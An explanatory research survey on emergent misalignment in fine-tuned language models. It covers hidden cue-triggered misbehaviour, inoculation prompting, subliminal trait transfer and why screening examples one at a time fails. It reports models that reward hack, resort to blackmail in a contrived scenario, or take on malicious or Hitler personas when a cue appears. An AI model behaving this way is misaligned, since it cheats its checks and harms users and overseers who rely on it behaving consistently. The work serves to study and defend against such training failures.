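Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its loss on bad examples by becoming worse either in general or only in contexts like those of the bad examples. Good chat examples discourage the general change, because a generally worse model would predict them badly, but they do little to prevent the context-specific one because they include no such contexts.

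Good examples don't prevent this even when they look much more like the bad ones. In another experiment, all the training examples were recipes, and a recipe contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish was fish. After training on a mix with 20 per cent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when the researchers changed "bored on a road trip" to "bored on a fishing trip" in a question, 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent were misaligned. These are selected questions, so the results don't show how large the effect is on average.

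Training on good examples afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good chat. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared on plain questions and fell to 0.41 per cent in the Python format, about ten times the plain-question rate. In one model, the misaligned answers in the Python format came from only two of the eight questions. This approach used fewer than two good examples for each bad one, compared with four in the mixture. One likely reason it worked better is that a model trained on a mixture keeps training on insecure code until the end.

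| Training | Plain questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, rest chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Python format |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, rest chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Python format |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, rest chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Python format |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, rest chat | Below 2.1% | 43.3% | Python format |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% | Python format |
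| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% | Mention of a class |

Something similar has happened in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to reward hack became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

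### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can't always delete bad examples, because the same example may also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting keeps the example but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, which the developer removes after training. Harmfulness tags also tie bad text to a marker, but an inoculation prompt relies on what its words already mean to the model.

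*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both traits. If every training prompt includes the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers in English but still often writes in capitals. If the instruction is to use capitals instead, the model learns to answer in Spanish and almost never writes in capitals.

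They think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so the Spanish in the training data adds little to the loss, and training does little to change how the model speaks in general. They tested this by first teaching a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it.

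The method also reduces emergent misalignment. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misbehaviour from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction, so a model inoculated this way will still write insecure code. The effect also depends on the instruction's wording. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one without that detail did not.

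In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found the method useful in four other settings. In one, they trained a base model on programming answers that all cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. Adding an instruction to write code that passes only that test made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model programmed better than before training, probably because even the cheating answers taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

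They also found that an instruction tends to work better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training, which gives a rough way to choose one. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the base model ignored the instructions, so they couldn't be ranked this way. Small changes in wording can also make an instruction less effective. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well for stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

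The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in its own reinforcement learning setup. Dubiński and colleagues and *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) both cite this result. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

### What inoculation leaves behind

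An instruction that explains bad behaviour during training, known as inoculation, can bring that behaviour back later. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request after inoculation. The behaviour can also return without such a request, so a developer can't dismiss the risk just because users rarely ask a chatbot to be evil.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" system prompt. The model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this. Across the system prompts they tried, the inoculated model's misalignment rate reached 31 per cent. Every bad example had the same system prompt, so the data didn't teach the model to distinguish that prompt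 from others with a similar form.

Another experiment trained a model on 90 questions answered with facts from Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same formatting as the 90. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs. Putting the instruction back in the prompt afterwards raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the model identify as Hitler in many answers. A different instruction, to answer like a well-known person from the twentieth century, worked in every run, and only very similar prompts undid it. Developers can't easily tell in advance how wide a range of prompts will undo an instruction's effect.

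Two changes to the training data reduce the remaining misalignment. The first is to use on-policy data, which means answers written by the model being trained. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that included an instruction to do so. When the instruction was restored in testing, 21.6 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on GPT-4.1's own answers also meant that prompts that merely resembled the instruction no longer had any effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

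The second method is to include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on answers written without reasoning, 18.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned under the restored instruction. The rate fell to 6.3 per cent when the training answers were written with reasoning that was then removed, and to 3.1 per cent when the reasoning was kept. The reasoning may work like a longer inoculation prompt, because it spells out that the user wants a wrong answer.

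Anthropic's reinforcement learning used both on-policy answers and reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. It may also be easier to find an innocent explanation for reward hacking than for a Nazi persona. But MacDiarmid and colleagues ran their tests without the inoculation prompt, so the 75 to 90 per cent reduction doesn't show how much misbehaviour remains when the prompt is present.

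### Weakening the cue

One remedy is to show the model how to behave without the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used data in which most answers combine a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as technical vocabulary and harmful financial advice. They inoculated those answers but paired a small set of clean ones with varied ordinary prompts. The clean answers were 5 per cent of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training run. On average across six combinations of models and traits, the resulting models showed the unwanted trait less often under unrelated prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted trait.

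The clean set must contain no bad answers, because letting them in substantially increased the unwanted trait. Adding the inoculation prompt to clean answers by mistake had little effect on unrelated prompts, and it weakened the prompt as a cue for the trait. When the researchers replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the trait became less common under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the number replaced.

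Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of added parameters. They train one adapter to produce the misbehaviour, freeze it, and leave it attached while they train a second on the task. Then they discard the first. Training puts less pressure on the second adapter to produce the misbehaviour because the first already does. The method left fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. It also worked for traits that a prompt couldn't bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it. The error margins are too wide to show how much better the method is overall.

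A developer can also try to remove the cue after training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained inoculated models to answer under the inoculation prompt as they would without it. In three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, misaligned answers under the prompt fell to near zero, and paraphrases of the prompt lost much of their effect. This is practical when the developer wrote the cue, but much harder when the cue is accidental and nobody knows about it, as with the Python format.

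*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tries to avoid accidental triggers by using a new token with no associations. A 120-billion-parameter model first read documents saying that AIs may misbehave when this token is present, then trained on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, it misbehaved on 17 per cent of a broad set of tests, compared with 41 per cent for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents. But similar prompts without the token still triggered misbehaviour, and the benefit did not appear reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting was about as effective against broad misbehaviour and more effective against risky advice.

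### Clean examples that make bad ones take effect

Adding clean data can also create a cue that the bad data alone would not have taught, as happened with the archaic bird names. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with misalignment when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. In one version, every example showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training.

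In another version, only 20 per cent of the examples showed reward hacking. The rest were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt. Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7 per cent, although the model had seen only a fifth as many bad examples. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5 per cent, about the same as before training. Each figure is an average over three runs, measured when misalignment under the inoculation prompt was at its highest during training, so typical rates are probably lower.

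The clean examples had to resemble the bad ones. When general instruction data replaced the clean examples, the rate was 9.7 per cent. With school mathematics it was 6.0 per cent, no higher than with bad examples alone.

The effect is clearest in experiments on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a "teacher" model that is told it is obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Teacher and student have to start from the same parameters, which suggests that the numbers carry faint traces of the trait that only a closely related model can pick up.

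Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72.0 per cent of the time and everyone else in English. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps had no effect, so the longer training wasn't the cause. When they removed the names from all the lists, the German disappeared.

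A simple regression model turns their explanation of the bird-name result, that clean examples show which feature of the prompt goes with the trait, into a formula. Here the two candidates are the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). With bad examples alone, training favours the task, because it is a much larger part of the prompt and a small change in how the model responds to it is enough. An ordinary chat doesn't contain the task, so the trait doesn't appear there. In a chat that contains the trigger, the student shows a fraction L of the teacher's trait:

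L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of bad ("poisoned") examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The constant a represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and c, which is much larger, represents how strongly it resists linking the trait to the trigger. q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the bad examples in everything but the trigger and the trait.

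Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to about 0.015, and L rises to 1/1.315, or about 0.76. Clean data that matches only slightly has a much weaker effect:

| Clean examples | L with close match (q = 1) | L with slight match (q = 0.01) |
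|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The formula also reflects the need for a minimum number of bad examples. With 500 bad examples instead of 5,000, L could never exceed 0.25, no matter how much clean data the developer added.

The model reproduces the general shape of the results, but Clarke and colleagues chose its constants for illustration rather than measuring them. It also can't explain why very large numbers of bad examples sometimes work alone, as when Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from about 50,000 of the teacher's lists without any clean ones. The language-model experiments used only two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA. When the researchers adjusted all of Gemma's parameters instead, the student learned the trait but, in most runs, lost it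 later in training. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who used clean examples to suppress an unwanted trait, because the studies measured the trait on different prompts. Clean examples under ordinary prompts teach a model to associate the trait with the cue, which makes the trait rarer elsewhere but can make it more common when the cue is present. Clean examples that include the cue weaken that association. To remove the trait rather than just confine it, a developer therefore needs good examples in the same contexts as the bad ones.

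### Screening examples one at a time

If the effect of an example depends on what surrounds it, a developer can't establish that a batch of data is safe by testing it alone. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, testing the inoculated examples alone would have found almost no misalignment, but mixing them with clean data would then have produced it. Reading the examples doesn't solve the problem either, since none of the teacher's lists contained a German word. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues likewise found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

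*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal research update from Google DeepMind, reports a related problem in fine-tuning data for Gemini, where filtering often does surprisingly little to remove an unwanted trait. Engels and Nanda studied models that were confused about the date or resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and traced both behaviours largely to the teacher model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not. This suggests that replacing a suspect answer with a good one can work better than deleting it. They still don't know which features of the remaining data carry the traits.

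Another approach is to judge the dataset as a whole before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given model worse in a particular way, such as more deceptive. When leading models were asked directly, the best of them ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another system reached 80 per cent by having one model investigate the dataset, then combining its findings with how common the failure was in other training runs and in the original model.

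The system's scores also helped a classifier find bad examples it had missed without them. When Chen and colleagues removed flagged examples from a real chat dataset, the trained models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. The forecasts cover a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, so a model with a favourable forecast could still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue that those questions lack.

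Finding such a cue is difficult for anyone who doesn't know what the bad examples looked like. Developers have their own training data, though, and can build tests from its formats, templates and subjects. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that before mixing data from different sources, developers remove features that reveal where an example came from, such as a supplier's template or a tag naming the model that wrote it. They haven't tested whether this works.
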